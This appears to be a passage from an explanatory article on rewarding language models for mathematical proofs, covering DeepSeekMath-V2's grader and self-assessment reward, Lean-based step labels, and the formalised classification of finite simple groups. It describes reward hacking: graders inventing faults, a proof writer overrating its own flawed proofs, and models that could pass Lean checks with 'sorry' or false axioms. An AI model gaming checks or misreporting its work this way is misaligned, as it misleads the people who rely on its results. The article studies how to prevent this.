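Petrov and colleagues also tried to automate the marking, which matters more for rewards. They gave three models a marking scheme and a correct solution for each problem, and two of them marked far too high. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, compared with 0.9 from the experts. The third, o4-mini, was closer to the experts but was biased towards proofs by OpenAI's models. Training a model on o3-mini's marks would have given it little incentive to write better proofs.

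### Training a grader and checking its criticisms

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a grader good enough to supply the reward. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.

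The grader is a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score. At first, its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematicians' score. The grader could therefore be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right low score even if it had made up the fault it listed.

To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored the grader's criticisms. The researchers used those scores to train a *criticism checker*, a model trained to assess whether the faults the grader reports are real and justify its score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the checker's verdict. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality figures came from the criticism checker itself, so they are weaker evidence than new marks from mathematicians would be.

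The researchers then trained a proof writer on the grader's scores. When they asked the writer to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the grader easily found flaws. They therefore had it add a self-assessment to every proof, and used this reward:

Reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 minus the gap between the writer's score for its own proof and the grader's score. The second is the criticism checker's verdict, which is assumed to be 1 in the table.

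| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (minor gaps) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor gaps) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal error) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatal error) | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error earns more than hiding it, and fixing it earns much more.

### Why the grader has to improve with the writer

If the grader mistakenly gives a fatally flawed proof a 1, and the writer also calls the proof complete, the writer can earn the full reward. As with human raters, training then favours mistakes that the grader misses, and a better writer makes subtler mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier for a similar reason.

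Shao and colleagues alternated between training the grader and training the writer, and used the writer's new proofs to improve the grader. Labelling the proofs by hand took longer as the errors became subtler, so they had the grader read each proof many times. Whenever it reported a fault, the criticism checker assessed the report several times, and the majority of those assessments determined whether the report was valid. A proof received the lowest score any reading gave it if the checker confirmed enough of the readings with that score, and it received 1 if no reading found a real fault. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

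Repeated reading helps if the grader detects a flaw at least some of the time. If it has a 20% chance of detecting the flaw on each independent reading, at least one of 16 readings will detect it about 97% of the time. But if the grader never detects that kind of flaw, the proof enters the training data as correct. The researchers say the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figure. Their argument for updating the grader is sensible, but they didn't test it by comparing their method with one that kept the same grader throughout.

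Mathematicians marked the final model's competition proofs, so those results don't depend on the grader's opinion. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. When it couldn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

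The proof score depended on human judgment throughout, since the grader was trained on mathematicians' opinions. But the mathematicians were looking for faults, as were the annotators who judged maths steps.

### Using formal proofs to label ordinary ones

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check every step. A developer can reward a model whenever its Lean proof *compiles*, meaning Lean accepts it. This score covers the reasoning as well as the result, because a single invalid step stops the proof from compiling.

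The reward is very strict, since a small error can make an otherwise good proof fail. Even so, Shao and colleagues report that Seed-Prover, a system that learned from this kind of feedback, also solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems.

Most proofs are still written in ordinary language. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to label the steps of such proofs without human annotators. They gave Claude models about 17,800 theorems and asked for numbered steps, each with a sentence of ordinary mathematics and the matching Lean code. They withheld Lean's feedback from the models, which might have used it to fix the mistakes the researchers wanted to collect.

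Lean then checked the code in order. As in the earlier human labelling, every step from the first failure onwards counted as incorrect. A step can fail because of clumsy code even when the mathematics is correct, so another model read the error message, tried one repair if the problem was only syntax, and classified the failure. The researchers kept incorrect proofs only if this model classified the failure as mathematical. This left 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps.

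They used these labels to train a judge that reads only ordinary language, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole proof:

Reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps that the judge labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Suppose the last two of six steps are wrong and the judge flags only the last one. Its step score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its reward is 0.65, with 0.35 from the steps and 0.30 from the verdict. Flagging all six steps would earn only 0.30, and flagging none would earn nothing. For a sound proof, the judge must label every step correct to get any step score.

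The researchers compared this judge with one trained the same way on OpenAI's human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Both started from the same 4-billion-parameter model. The tests use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Before training | Human step labels | Lean step labels | Claude Fable 5.1, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
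| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

Training on the Lean labels gave better results on four of the five tests. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same source as the training data, so the other tests are better evidence. Training on the human labels gave clearly better results on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble the ones OpenAI's annotators marked. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to solve problems by rewarding only its final answers, and it got better at solving them but no better at judging proofs.

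The advantage was much smaller when the judges had to pick a good proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem. The judge trained on Lean labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the one trained on human labels and 32.4% for random choice. The researchers suggest using such judges to reward proof writers, but they haven't tested this.

Lean checks code exactly, but the label it gives to the matching sentence can still be wrong. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error and found 13 sound in each set. Most of these were probably good steps with faulty code. The researchers also didn't train a judge on a language model's labels for the same proofs, so some of the gain may come from training on full proofs instead of short solutions, and not from Lean.

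### Fifteen thousand pages of expert-checked proof

The classification of finite simple groups lets us compare expert judgement with formal checking on a very large proof. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Remmert and Waldecker discuss the roles of trust and consensus in this work in *Big mathematics*.

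In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the whole proof. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, but most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages.

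The most serious gap concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a crucial claim in a 1986 proof fails for a group called PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to fill the gap with a new result that builds on Solomon's work from 1976. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) points out that the theorem itself is true.

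The experts were therefore right about the theorem but missed a bad step for 40 years. In a model's solution, this would count as a trace error. A grader trained on expert marks can inherit such oversights, whereas Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. But Lean's rejection of a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is still true, which the experts judged correctly here. This is only one case, and a famous theorem gets far more scrutiny than most.

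### What the checker leaves to people

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean code looks right, but it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it in Lean. Excluding too many cases would be more dangerous for a reward, because it could leave a true statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one.

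Checking that a theorem is stated correctly can take a lot of work. The statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The author considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right. If a definition had described the wrong group, the list would probably have missed a real one, and the theorem would have been false.

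Lean code can also prove less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released 722 maths papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said it did. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that users can skip a proof with the command "sorry" or add false axioms. A model rewarded whenever its code compiles could learn these tricks, so developers need to reject code that uses them.

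A valid Lean proof doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is sound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared parts of Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers it drew on. Some intermediate results in the Lean proof were narrower or used different definitions, though none of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error. Rewarding only the Lean proof would therefore do little to improve the written proof that people read.

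A correct proof may teach its readers very little. First Proof's reviewers judged exposition as well as correctness and found it generally weak. Even the system that solved nine of the ten problems got negative average scores on a third of its responses. Exposition matters for later research. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do new things, some with practical value.

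DeepSeek's marking scheme gave some credit for clarity, since a full score required clearly justified steps, but Lean accepts a correct proof even if it is unreadable. Formal checking can still help the people who do it. Slides from the Lean (2026) project describe how a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified a difficult proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating "the thick jungle that this proof is".
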